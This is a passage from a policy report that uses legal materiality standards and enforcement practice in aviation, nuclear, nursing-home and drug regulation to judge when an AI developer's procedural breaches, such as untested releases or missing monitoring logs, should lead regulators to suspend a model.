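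That court asked whether the missing paperwork made the processing unlawful, and the CJEU ruled that it did not. Unlawful processing would have entitled the applicant to demand that the office erase the data or restrict its use. Processing needs a legal basis, such as consent or a public task, and must respect basic principles. The duties to keep records and divide responsibilities appear in a separate part of the GDPR and carry lower maximum fines for companies, €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover instead of €20 million or 4%. The documents help to protect people's rights, but the CJEU found that their absence does not prove that anyone has violated those rights.

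The applicant could still complain to the data protection authority or claim compensation for any damage. The authority could order the migration office to comply within a set period, in effect a cure period. Data protection authorities can also restrict or ban processing, and some have used this power against chatbots. Individuals are less able to stop processing through the courts. MLex's *GDPR provides no judicial remedy to stop further unlawful data processing* (2025) reports a later CJEU ruling that people who have not requested erasure cannot rely on the GDPR alone to obtain an order against further unlawful processing.

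The two courts applied different laws and considered different remedies, so their decisions do not conflict. The missing steps also had different functions. In South Wales, a proper check might have revealed that the software treated some groups worse, and clear rules would have limited whom the police could search for. In Germany, the missing documents would have described processing for which the office could have had a separate legal basis, and completing them would not have changed what the office was allowed to do with the file.

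This suggests that AI auditors could usefully ask whether the missing step would have revealed something about the system or limited its use, or would only have recorded what the company was doing anyway. The CJEU did not make this a general rule, and much of its reasoning depended on how the GDPR arranges its duties. A document's name is also a poor guide to what the document does. Monitoring logs, for example, are records, but they may be the only way to detect misuse of a model.

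### Breaches B and C under the Allied-Signal test

The seriousness of Breach B, in which the developer tested the model before its final round of training, depends on facts that an auditor can probably establish. If the earlier version scored far below the threshold and the final training only changed the model's tone, the auditor has little reason to doubt the decision to release it. A judge following Allied-Signal would probably let the model run while the developer tested the final version. The doubt would be serious if the earlier score was close to the threshold or the final training covered subjects in the dangerous-capability test.

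The disruption from suspending a model depends on who uses it. A company that can switch to another model for a few days loses little, but a hospital that has built the model into its daily work may not be able to switch safely. The developer could reduce the disruption by suspending only the functions that the missing test was meant to cover. It can also turn a model back on more easily than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have recovered fees it had refunded.

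The Allied-Signal factors cover the doubt about a decision and the disruption from interrupting it, but they do not separately include the harm that may occur if the decision stays in force. In a dispute over fees, this omission matters little because the agency can return the money. It matters more for AI because nobody can undo the harm if a released model helps somebody build a weapon. A regulator would have to add this danger to the seriousness of the defect. Even if a retest takes only three days, the regulator still has to compare the danger with the disruption, because a suspension would interrupt service for only three days, but leaving the model on would also expose the public to only three more days of risk.

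For Breach B, the reasonable course is to leave the model running while the developer promptly retests it, if the earlier results gave a wide margin and the later training was minor. If either condition is not met, the developer should suspend at least the affected functions until it has the new score.

Breach C is procedurally more serious, because the executive skipped the safety committee's review. Souter's example of the missing public consultation and the reversal in Hippolyte are both reasons for caution about assuming that the committee would have agreed. But under Allied-Signal, it also matters whether the release was the right choice. If the model passed all its tests by a wide margin, a judge could accept that the committee would probably approve it now. Under Schwabe's reading of Seven County, this would be enough to keep the model running. Altrip would be stricter, because the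 developer's own files would have to support that conclusion and the judge would also consider how serious the omission was.

A late review has its own weaknesses. In Bridges, the judges emphasised that an authority must consider equality both before and after adopting a policy. Committee members may feel pressure to approve a model that customers already rely on, especially if it is earning money while they deliberate. Suspending it would relieve some of that pressure. But experience with the model since March could make their decision better informed than the original one would have been.

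Both options are manageable because the committee can meet within days. If the test results were close to a threshold, or if the executive avoided the committee because somebody expected it to object, the developer should suspend the model until the committee decides. Otherwise, the model could stay in use for a short cure period, ending on a fixed date when the developer must switch it off unless the committee has approved it.

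## Materiality in securities law and financial audits

The accounts of a large company usually contain some mistakes, so investors, auditors and judges need a way to pick out the ones that matter, which American law calls material. Auditors also check the procedures that should catch mistakes, and they may report a serious defect in a procedure even if every figure is right. An auditor of an AI deployment who finds a skipped safety step but no known harm is in much the same position.

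### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five people on TSC's ten-member board. The board proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National, and the shareholders agreed after receiving a statement that recommended the sale. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

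A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would make companies so afraid of lawsuits that they would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Justice Thurgood Marshall instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the missing fact important when voting. The fact has to significantly change the "total mix" of information. The missing chairmanship did not clearly meet this test, because the statement had already disclosed National's shares and its five board seats.

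Northway did not have to prove that the vote would have gone the other way. Marshall accepted that a court would ideally determine whether fully informed shareholders would have approved the sale, but nobody can know this with certainty. He resolved such doubts in the shareholders' favour, partly because the company's managers control what the statement contains.

### Weighing events that may never happen

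In Basic v. Levinson (1988, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered when facts about an event that may not happen are material. It held that the materiality of merger talks depends on a balance between the probability of the merger and its magnitude for the company. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although talks were under way for at least part of that period. Shareholders who sold before the company announced the merger said the denials had cost them money.

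A simple way to apply this test is to multiply an event's probability by its effect on the share price. Suppose a share trades at $20 and a merger would raise it to $30. A 10% chance of the merger is worth 0.10 × $10, or $1 a share. A 90% chance of winning a contract that would add 50 cents to the price is worth 45 cents a share. The merger therefore matters more to an investor, even though it is much less likely. The Court did not require this calculation or set a figure above which an event becomes material.

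Basic wanted a clear rule that merger talks became material only once the companies agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Justice Harry Blackmun replied that a rule that makes one fact decisive will always cover too much or too little. His argument also counts against a fixed list of breaches that suspend an AI system. But the Court was deciding a suit for damages years after the talks, and a clear rule is more useful to a regulator who has to act within days.

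The Court rejected another bright-line test for materiality in Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011). According to the law firm Proskauer, a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm to users were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* explains that investors did not have to allege statistical significance, because the question was still what a reasonable investor would find important. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not dismiss worrying incidents merely because there were too few to prove a pattern.

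### Why 5% is only a first step

Many accountants adopted a rule of thumb that an error below 5% is immaterial unless something egregious lies behind it, such as theft by senior managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, addresses this rule in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) with the example of a company that overstates its profit by 4%. The SEC's staff accept the 5% threshold as a first step, but write that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

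A small error can matter because of what it hides. If a company with billions of dollars in sales loses $1 million but reports a profit of $1 million, the error is tiny relative to its sales but hides a loss. The bulletin also lists errors that conceal a missed earnings forecast, a breach of a loan agreement or an unlawful transaction, and errors that increase managers' pay. Errors that are individually small can be material together.

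A fixed cut-off would also show managers how far they could safely falsify the accounts. The SEC's staff say that intent does not by itself make an error material, but that it can be strong evidence of materiality, because managers who manipulate a figure presumably expect investors to care about it.

Some duties apply even to immaterial errors. Companies must keep reasonably accurate records, and an auditor who discovers an illegal act must make sure the board's audit committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. SEC staff do not expect companies to spend large sums correcting small mistakes, but see little excuse for leaving a mistake that is cheap to fix. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring developers to record and correct almost every breach, and considering suspension only for material ones.

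The bulletin gives the staff's view and is not a binding rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts thought the bulletin had held up well after 25 years, although one of them was Lynn Turner, its architect. Its flexibility also helps companies, whose managers often argue that an error well above 5% is immaterial because profits were unusually low that year. An AI developer that graded its own breaches would be similarly tempted to argue that serious ones were immaterial.

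### Three grades of control failure

A financial control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as a second signature on large payments. The rules for auditing these controls are in the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007). The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard has three grades of failure:

| Grade | Meaning | What the auditor does |
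|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or badly carried out, so staff doing their normal work cannot prevent or detect errors in time | Tells management in writing and informs the audit committee |
| Significant deficiency | The failure is less severe than a material weakness but deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting | Tells the audit committee in writing |
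| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Tells management and the audit committee in writing, and issues an adverse opinion |

Auditors grade a control deficiency by how large an error it could let through and whether there is a reasonable possibility that it will. The grade "does not depend on whether a misstatement actually has occurred". If a clerk can approve very large payments to himself, the company may have a material weakness even if he has never taken any money. The auditor does not have to express the risk as a percentage.

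The auditor must test a control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. The judges in Bridges made a similar point when they refused to count the lack of proven bias in the police's favour. A company can reduce the severity of a failure by showing that another control covers the same risk, but only if that control is precise enough to catch a material error.

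### What follows from a material weakness

In an adverse opinion, the auditor tells shareholders that the company's controls are not effective and identifies the material weakness. The accounts may still be accurate, and the auditor can do extra checks to find out. The company has a strong reason to fix the weakness, because it cannot get a clean opinion until it does. But AS 2201 does not require the company to stop doing business, and a material weakness does not automatically halt trading in its shares.

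It is hard to judge how well findings of material weakness predict false accounts, because auditors report some weaknesses only after the errors are known. AS 2201 treats a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as a sign of a material weakness, so a restatement may itself lead the auditor to report one. Anyone counting how often weaknesses precede restatements would have to leave out these cases, or the findings would look more predictive than they are.

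The absence of an automatic halt after an adverse audit opinion is weak support for leaving an AI system running. An investor who reads the opinion can sell the shares or demand a lower price, and the company can correct its accounts. People who might be injured by a misused AI model may never see the audit report, and they can't protect themselves by selling an asset.

The auditor's opinion covers the controls on a single date, usually the end of the financial year. A company that repairs a control early enough for the auditor to test the new version can still receive a clean opinion. If AI auditors followed this practice strictly, a developer could fix its testing procedure in August and pass in September, even though it never properly tested the model it released in March. An AI audit would instead need to cover the current procedure and every model still in use that was released under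 the old one.

### When the customer keeps paying

Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) concerned a different kind of evidence, namely what the recipient of a false statement does after learning the truth. According to FindLaw's text of the decision, a teenager named Yarushka Rivera received counselling at a Massachusetts clinic through Medicaid, the public health programme for poor and disabled people. She died of a seizure in 2009 after a bad reaction to a drug the clinic had prescribed. Her parents discovered that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed, and they sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money.

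In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a breach of the rules makes a bill fraudulent only if the breach is material to the government's decision to pay. Labeling a rule a condition of payment does not by itself make a breach material, and neither does the government's right to refuse payment. Akin Gump's *Three Years After Escobar* explains that judges look at how the recipient of the bill, here the government, actually behaved or was likely to behave. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of a breach, the Court said, this is "very strong evidence" that the broken rule was not material, a passage the Yale Journal on Regulation expected lawyers to cite "endlessly." Evidence that the government consistently refuses to pay over the same breach suggests that the rule is material.

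This is a sensible way to test a customer's claims. A buyer who calls a rule essential but never acts when suppliers break it probably doesn't believe it is. The same reasoning gives a developer some protection against an arbitrary regulator. If a regulator has for years accepted reports that were a few days late, it would be unfair to start treating one late report as grounds for suspension without warning.

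But a customer may have other reasons to keep paying. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports people who report fraud, calls the decision's treatment of continued payment a loophole. When the case returned to the lower court, Taxpayers Against Fraud's *U.S. ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Service II* argued that payments made while a lawsuit is pending do not show that a breach was immaterial. Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016) reports that the appeal court again allowed the parents' case to proceed. Massachusetts had paid the bills without knowing about the unlicensed staff. After an investigation found breaches of more than a dozen regulations, the clinic agreed to a remedial plan. A state can leave a clinic open while it corrects its staffing and still consider licences important.

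The inference is weaker still for a safety regulator. A regulator may tolerate a breach because it has too few staff to pursue it, or because hospitals depend on the system and have no substitute ready. Other people bear much of the risk of that decision, so it is weak evidence of how much the broken rule matters to them. Tolerance could also grow if each breach the regulator let pass counted as evidence that the next was immaterial. A regulator could avoid this by recording its reasons whenever it leaves a system running. A note that the developer has thirty days to repeat a test would show that the regulator considered the test important.

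### What "material" could mean for AI

Financial auditors can judge whether an error is material by comparing it with a company's profit or total assets. AI safety has no such total, but auditors will still need a definition of "material", partly because the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, uses the phrase "material deviations". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) borrows much from financial auditing, but defines compliance as meeting all of a fixed set of criteria. Because this definition has no grades of severity, a system could fail for a late form as well as for a missing capability test.

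Under a test adapted from TSC, a breach would be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a careful person deciding whether to release the model, or keep it running, would have considered the missing information important. Under a similar adaptation of AS 2201, which covers controls, a developer would have a material weakness if there were a reasonable possibility that its procedures would fail to prevent or detect a dangerous capability or serious misuse in time. The capability thresholds in the developer's framework could help define "dangerous", but lax thresholds would make a finding of material weakness easier to avoid. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum thresholds.

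On this scale, Breach A, the report filed three days late, is a deficiency. It would become a significant deficiency if the developer were repeatedly late or deliberately held the report back. A deliberate delay, like a manipulated profit figure, would suggest that somebody expected the contents to matter.

Breach B is a material weakness if the developer's release procedure cannot ensure that staff test the version they intend to release. If the current model now passes the test, that would remove much of the reason to suspend it. But the same fault could let a dangerous model through later, so the developer should still repair the procedure before releasing another. Breach B could instead be a significant deficiency if a second check reliably catches models that have changed substantially since their last test.

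In Breach C, an executive released the model without the safety committee's review. AS 2201 emphasizes the risk of managers overriding controls, and it lists ineffective oversight by the audit committee as a sign of a material weakness. If one executive can bypass the safety committee, every safeguard that depends on the committee is less reliable. The breach is therefore a material weakness unless someone else with the power to stop the release examined the same evidence.

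The grade for Breach D, the gap in the monitoring logs, depends on what failed. If the monitors kept working and staff received their alerts, losing the saved records is probably a significant deficiency. If the monitors stopped, serious misuse could have gone unnoticed for six weeks, which makes the breach a material weakness. Billing records would not lower that grade, because they show how much customers used the model but not what they used it for. The auditor should assign the higher grade until the developer shows that the monitors were working.

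## How aviation, nuclear and health regulators respond to inspection findings

The agencies that inspect airlines, reactors, nursing homes and drug factories can restrict or stop an activity. Their inspectors usually arrive while the planes are flying or patients are taking the medicine, and many of the breaches they find have not hurt anybody. The agencies have therefore written down which breaches call for an immediate response, which ones the operator may correct while it continues to operate, and often how long the correction may take.

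### Two levels of finding in European aviation

European aviation authorities inspect the organisations that build, maintain and fly aircraft, and sort the breaches they find into two levels. *Addressing EASA Regulatory findings when received by an EASA Third Country Organisation* (2024), a guide by the training firm Sofema Aviation Services, quotes the rule that after a Level 1 finding, the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the organisation's activities. Depending on the extent of the problem, the authority may also revoke the organisation's certificate, or suspend all or part of it until the organisation corrects the breach. After a Level 2 finding, the authority sets a deadline that suits the breach, initially no more than three months away. Britain kept both levels after leaving the EU, and the UK CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations* applies them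 to companies that maintain aircraft.

Level 1 covers any "significant non-compliance" that lowers safety or seriously endangers a flight, in the wording quoted by Sofema Aviation Services. The authority does not have to show that anyone was harmed. Sofema Online's *Understanding Level 1 and Level 2 Findings in EASA Audits* gives the example of a company that certifies an aircraft as airworthy without the required inspections. Its Level 2 examples include incomplete documentation and small gaps in a training programme. These are a trainer's illustrations and do not bind an authority. The rules themselves also class refusing to let inspectors in and using falsified documents to obtain or keep a certificate as Level 1.

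Inspectors have a good deal of freedom when they choose the level, because "significant" is a matter of judgement. But once the authority has issued a Level 1 finding, it must restrict something, however inconvenient that is for the airline. An organisation has three months to correct a Level 2 finding and faces a Level 1 finding if it fails. Sofema Aviation Services warns that, to close a finding, the organisation must explain the root cause and say how it will prevent a repetition, as well as repair the fault.

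In the invented case, Breach B looks much like the missing airworthiness inspection, because the developer released a version of the model that it had not tested. But a required aircraft inspection often checks for a fault that engineers have seen before, such as a crack in a known place, while a capability test may check for an ability that no earlier model had. The result of the missing test is therefore harder to guess, which is a reason to be stricter with the AI developer.

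### The cap on Boeing's production

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded to widespread breaches at Boeing with measures short of closure. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA temporarily grounded that model in the United States and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage.

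According to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024), Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13. FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* gives six failures for Spirit, but TipRanks' *FAA audit of Boeing’s 737 MAX production process found many issues* reports six passes and seven failures, so FLYING probably swapped the passes and failures. TipRanks also reports 97 alleged breaches and that Boeing failed a check on the door plug. FAA head Mike Whitaker said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" to tool management and the order in which employees did the work.

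The FAA let the factory keep running but barred Boeing from increasing production. finanzen.at reports that the FAA announced this before it published the audit results, so the accident was at least part of the reason. According to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*, the FAA held Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month until October 2025, when it allowed 42. In May 2026 it approved 47, after Boeing had tested its production system at that rate and FAA inspectors had reviewed the lines.

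By July, Boeing was trying to stabilise production at 47 and planned to go to 52 next, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which calls the original cap "unprecedented". In the same month, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA gave Boeing back its authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still needed to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new production line.

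An AI regulator could copy both measures. Instead of suspending a model, it could forbid the developer to add customers, connect new tools or release a successor until an auditor has checked the fixes. It could also take away the developer's right to approve its own releases, which would suit Breach C, where an executive bypassed the safety committee. But a cap on expansion does little about danger that is already present. If the untested model in Breach B can help somebody build a weapon, a single existing customer could use it to do so. The cap suits faults whose risk grows with the number of users, or faults in how the company develops its next product.

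It is unclear whether the cap made Boeing's planes safer, because most of the public assurances come from Boeing and the FAA, which both have reasons to present the recovery as a success. Critics who think the FAA was too lenient could point out that Boeing kept delivering aircraft despite failing more than a third of its product audits. The FAA's defenders could answer that it inspected the production lines more closely while the cap was in force, and that a complete halt would have punished airlines for faults in work that inspectors could check plane by plane.

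### How the American nuclear regulator grades a breach

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades breaches more finely than the aviation authorities do. Its inspectors first look for a "performance deficiency". NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines this as a failure to meet a legal requirement or a standard the plant set for itself, where the plant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Inspectors do not routinely mention minor deficiencies in their reports, but the plant must still correct every violation of a legal requirement, even a minor one.

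A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding and receives a colour. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since May, bases the colour on how much the breach increased the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Safety significance | Added frequency of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
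| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a second scale, with thresholds ten times lower, for large early releases of radioactive material. For some subjects, such as security, it also relies on qualitative criteria.

The calculation depends on how long the fault lasted. Suppose poor maintenance disables a backup pump, and running without it adds 20 in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage. If the pump is out of service for three months, the added risk is 0.25 × 20, or 5 in a million, and the finding is White. If it is out for two weeks, the added risk is about 0.8 in a million, and the finding is Green. The NRC counts this risk even if the pump was never needed during that time.

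The colour the NRC assigns to a finding helps determine how closely it supervises the plant afterwards. Even Red, the most serious grade, does not mean the reactor must close, since the NRC accepts that enough safety margin may remain to protect the public. The grade would often come too late to inform a decision on closure anyway, because the NRC aims to settle the grade within 255 days of identifying the problem.

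AI auditors could adopt the graded scale that nuclear regulators use, but not the risk estimates behind it. Nuclear engineers can estimate how a broken pump changes the chance of an accident because they know which other systems would also have to fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how a skipped capability test changes the chance of a catastrophe. Even with good models, outsiders may find the grades hard to follow. The watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert mocks the NRC's color-coded grades as a "crayon" system in its *Confusing Report Card*. At the Peach Bottom plant, the NRC chose Green for a problem with a pump valve and a preliminary White for a power-supply fault that had triggered an automatic reactor shutdown. The group's complaint is evidence that the system is confusing, but not that either grade was wrong.

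Inspectors may also drop an issue if the requirement is ambiguous and resolving it would take considerable effort. NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) allows this only if the issue could not rank above Green, or above the lowest of the four severity levels used for other violations. The rule spares inspectors long arguments about minor issues. If an AI regulator adopted it without that condition, developers would gain by writing vague commitments. Auditors who followed the condition could seldom drop an issue with a capability test, because they could rarely rule out a serious result.

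### Breaches that keep the regulator in the dark

The NRC has a separate process for violations that don't suit its colour ratings. It covers violations that are wilful, that contributed to actual harm or that interfere with the NRC's work, such as giving the agency incomplete information, failing to report something or changing the plant without the required approval. A false report may not add to the calculated risk of core damage, but it can stop the NRC from learning about a fault that does. Unless a violation is minor, inspectors assign it a severity level from IV to I, with I the most serious. The agency can respond with a notice, a fine or, according to NRC enforcement guidance, an order to modify, suspend or revoke a licence.

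On this track, the late risk report in Breach A would be a reporting failure, and a three-day delay would probably be minor. But if somebody held the report back to hide a bad result, the regulator could treat the delay as wilful without first calculating how much danger it caused.

The NRC recently relaxed its rules on a failure comparable to Breach D, the gap in the monitoring logs. Until August 2026, a "compromised ability to assess dose", meaning that a plant could not properly determine how much radiation somebody had received, could put a finding above Green. NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed that threshold, and the same failure now only indicates that a deficiency is more than minor. The change is weak support for a developer seeking leniency over missing logs. Radiation protection staff can often estimate a dose from other measurements, such as the radiation level in a room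 and the time a worker spent there, but the developer has no such substitute if nobody recorded what users asked the model to do.

### Shutdown clocks

A reactor's licence determines whether it may keep running when equipment fails. It lists the equipment that must work and sets a time limit for repairs. Under the NRC's standard text for Westinghouse reactors, for example, a plant has seven days to repair a failed pump. If it misses that deadline, operators must stop the chain reaction within six hours of the deadline and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36 hours of it. The seven days normally start when a senior operator on duty determines that the plant no longer meets the requirement, so the plant doesn't wait for a panel to grade the breach.

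If a second pump fails while the first is still out of service, a much shorter default time limit replaces the seven days. Under NRC specifications for another reactor design, operators then have one hour to prepare for a shutdown. The same document warns operators not to use the default limit as an "operational convenience" by taking both safety systems out of service on purpose. Such limits date back to at least 1980, when NRC wording gave plants a fixed number of hours to reach each stage of a shutdown.

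Fixed repair deadlines can be too rigid, because a failed pump is more dangerous on some days than on others. Some nuclear plants are therefore allowed to calculate a longer repair time based on current risk, up to 30 days, but must recalculate it when other equipment fails. Deadlines can also be too lenient when faults overlap. The NRC notes that a plant could in theory repair each fault as the next begins and run indefinitely without ever fully meeting its licence, so it requires a limit on the total time a plant can operate this way. An AI developer with several open breaches could do something similar if each breach had its own deadline, so a regulator would need to set a final date for fixing all of them.

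The licence terms also cover missed tests, the closest nuclear counterpart to Breach B. A plant that discovers it has skipped a scheduled equipment test gets a limited time to carry it out before it must treat the equipment as out of service. This extra time is based on the assumption that the equipment will probably pass, which is reasonable for a pump that has passed the same test many times but less reasonable for a new model that nobody has tested in its final form.

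A week with a broken pump is tolerable largely because another pump can do the job. Requiring a backup would make sense for AI too. If the developer in Breach B has a separate, working filter that blocks dangerous requests, a few days for a retest are easier to accept. If the missing test was the only reason for believing the model safe, the developer is more like a plant with both pumps out.

### Scope and severity in nursing homes

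The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the inspection rules for American nursing homes that receive public money. Inspectors judge how severe each breach is and how widely it occurs, and the two ratings together assign it one of twelve letters on a grid. The grid below follows NursingHome411's *Scope Severity Grid* (2025). The remedies come from *Guide Enforcement and Remedies for Nursing Homes* (2021), the same advocacy group's summary of the CMS manual. The automatic fine in the top row comes from a 2016 policy.

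| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy to residents' health or safety | J | K | L | Plan of correction and an automatic fine |
| Actual harm, but no immediate jeopardy | G | H | I | Plan of correction and at least one category 2 remedy |
| No actual harm, but potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F | Plan of correction; at least one category 1 remedy for D or E, or category 2 for F |
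| No actual harm, with potential for minimal harm | A | B | C | Plan of correction for B and C; for A, only a commitment to correct |

Category 1 remedies include state monitoring and compulsory staff training. Category 2 remedies are heavier and include fines and refusing to pay for new residents. A widespread breach that has hurt nobody (F) calls for the same category of remedy as an isolated breach that has caused actual harm (G). Immediate jeopardy also includes breaches that have injured nobody but are likely to cause serious injury or death.

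Before September 2016, nursing homes often had a chance to correct a breach before CMS imposed a penalty. AAPC's *Expect an Automatic Penalty for Immediate Jeopardy Deficiency*, a trade newsletter article, warned them that an immediate-jeopardy finding would now bring a fine without a chance to correct the breach first. CMS proposed changes to the policy a year later, and Center for Medicare Advocacy (2017) and other groups that represent residents strongly opposed them. They pointed out that the 2016 policy had widened the grounds for immediate remedies at some of the worst homes in the country. A later CMS memo excluded breaches that a home had corrected before the inspection from the criteria for immediate remedies. CMS issued a new version of the enforcement chapter of its *State Operations Manual* (2026) in June, so some details may have changed since these disputes.

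The exclusion for corrected breaches makes sense if the correction removes the danger. But it would fail to account for an AI model that was released before the developer fixed its procedure and is still in use.

Regulators don't always close a home that receives the worst grade. *Regulatory Review* explains that CMS or the state may use other remedies alongside or instead of ending the home's agreement with the public programmes. Closure would force frail people to move, so officials have a good reason to try fines and monitoring first. A regulator considering whether to suspend a model that a hospital depends on faces a milder form of the same problem.

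The grid has no grade for unknown severity or scope. An inspector who finds an unlocked medicine cabinet can usually judge how many residents could have reached it. In Breach B, severity depends on the result of the missing test, and scope depends on how many people could exploit any weakness the test would have found, so an auditor would have to guess both. An AI version of the grid would need a default grade for unknown severity, and a high default would give the developer a reason to run the test quickly.

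### Medicines made outside the rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against a medicine without finding anything wrong with the medicine itself. Under American law, a drug is adulterated if its manufacturer does not follow current good manufacturing practice, the required methods and controls for making drugs.

FDA investigators visited a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025, and the agency published its findings the following April in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The company had used AI agents, though only as an office tool, to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents, which was itself a breach. The company had also never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably produced what it should. When investigators pointed this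 out, the company replied that it did not know validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier AI-related warning letters concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device. A lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not think the letter meant the agency opposed AI. The FDA's letter supports this reading, since it allows the company to use AI again if an authorised person in its quality unit reviews and clears the output.

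The case involved much more than paperwork. Investigators also saw insects and filth in the factory, and the company sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. But the FDA did not need to find a contaminated batch to object to the missing tests. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, so it had no scientific evidence that every batch was clean. As in Bridges, the case about police face recognition, not knowing of a defect did not excuse failing to check for one.

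The FDA also criticised the quality unit for failing to make sure staff reviewed production records before releasing each drug. This closely parallels Breach C, because the required review before release never took place. The agency treated the missing review as a violation without asking whether the reviewers would have approved the batch.

The FDA labelled the products "adulterated" but did not demand an immediate recall. The company had already stopped production, but some of its products remained on sale. The FDA asked how the company would verify that these met their specifications, and told it to act quickly if complaints or tests revealed a problem, with a recall if necessary. It gave the company 15 working days to reply and warned that failure to correct the violations could lead to seizure of the products or a court order. The company must notify the FDA before resuming production,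 and the agency advised it to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation. AI law could similarly separate the finding of a breach from the decision to suspend. A model released without a required test would be in breach from the first day, but the regulator would decide whether to suspend it based on the danger and how long the test would take.

If a company has submitted false or unreliable data, the FDA can use its Application Integrity Policy to stop reviewing that company's applications until the company shows which data are sound. The agency does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous, because it cannot judge the drug without reliable data. Like the cap on Boeing, the policy mainly affects what the company may do next; it does not by itself take existing medicines off the market.

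### Grounds for stopping without proof of harm

Missing evidence of safety can be enough for a stop in both aviation and medicine, but the agencies respond at different speeds. An aviation authority must restrict a maintenance company immediately after a Level 1 finding, while the FDA let Purolea's remaining products stay on sale while it waited for answers. Part of the reason may be that the aviation authority has to deal with only one organisation, whereas the medicine is already in shops and homes. An AI model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw than the medicine. If the developer has published the weights, suspension achieves much less because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

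The three systems here that address dishonesty all treat it as a separate ground for action. European authorities classify falsified documents as a Level 1 finding, the NRC handles wilful violations outside its colour scale, and the FDA can stop reviewing a company's applications. A lie gives the regulator reason to doubt everything else the company has submitted, including the evidence that other safeguards work, whereas an honest mistake bears on one test or report. If the auditor in Breach D found that somebody had deleted the logs on purpose, the regulator would have grounds to restrict the model even if billing records suggested little use that summer, because the developer might have altered those records too.

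Failure to correct a breach on time can also turn a modest finding into a reason to stop operations. Aviation regulators raise the finding to Level 1, and the nuclear licence requires a shutdown. Neither regulator has to show that the original fault became more dangerous. This makes initial leniency easier to defend, provided that the deadline is enforced and suits the work. Three months may be reasonable for an airline rewriting its training programme, but the developer in Breach B already has the model and the test, so it should need only days.

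## What a breach says about risk, and when stopping is worth the cost

Simple arithmetic can help decide whether the model in Breach B should keep running until the developer has tested the released version. It shows how much the missing test matters and how large a danger would justify the cost of a suspension. Nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier model, so the probabilities and dollar amounts in the worked examples are invented.

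### What a missing test costs

Suppose developers release 10,000 models, and 200 of them (2%) have a dangerous defect. A test catches 90% of the defective models but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound ones.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,330 models that pass, 20 are defective, or about 0.21%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

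(0.02 × 0.10) ÷ (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0021

A model that skipped the test keeps its original risk of 2%, about nine times that of a model that passed, but it is still 98% likely to be sound. Both figures are correct, and people who want a suspension will quote the ninefold difference while the developer quotes the 98%.

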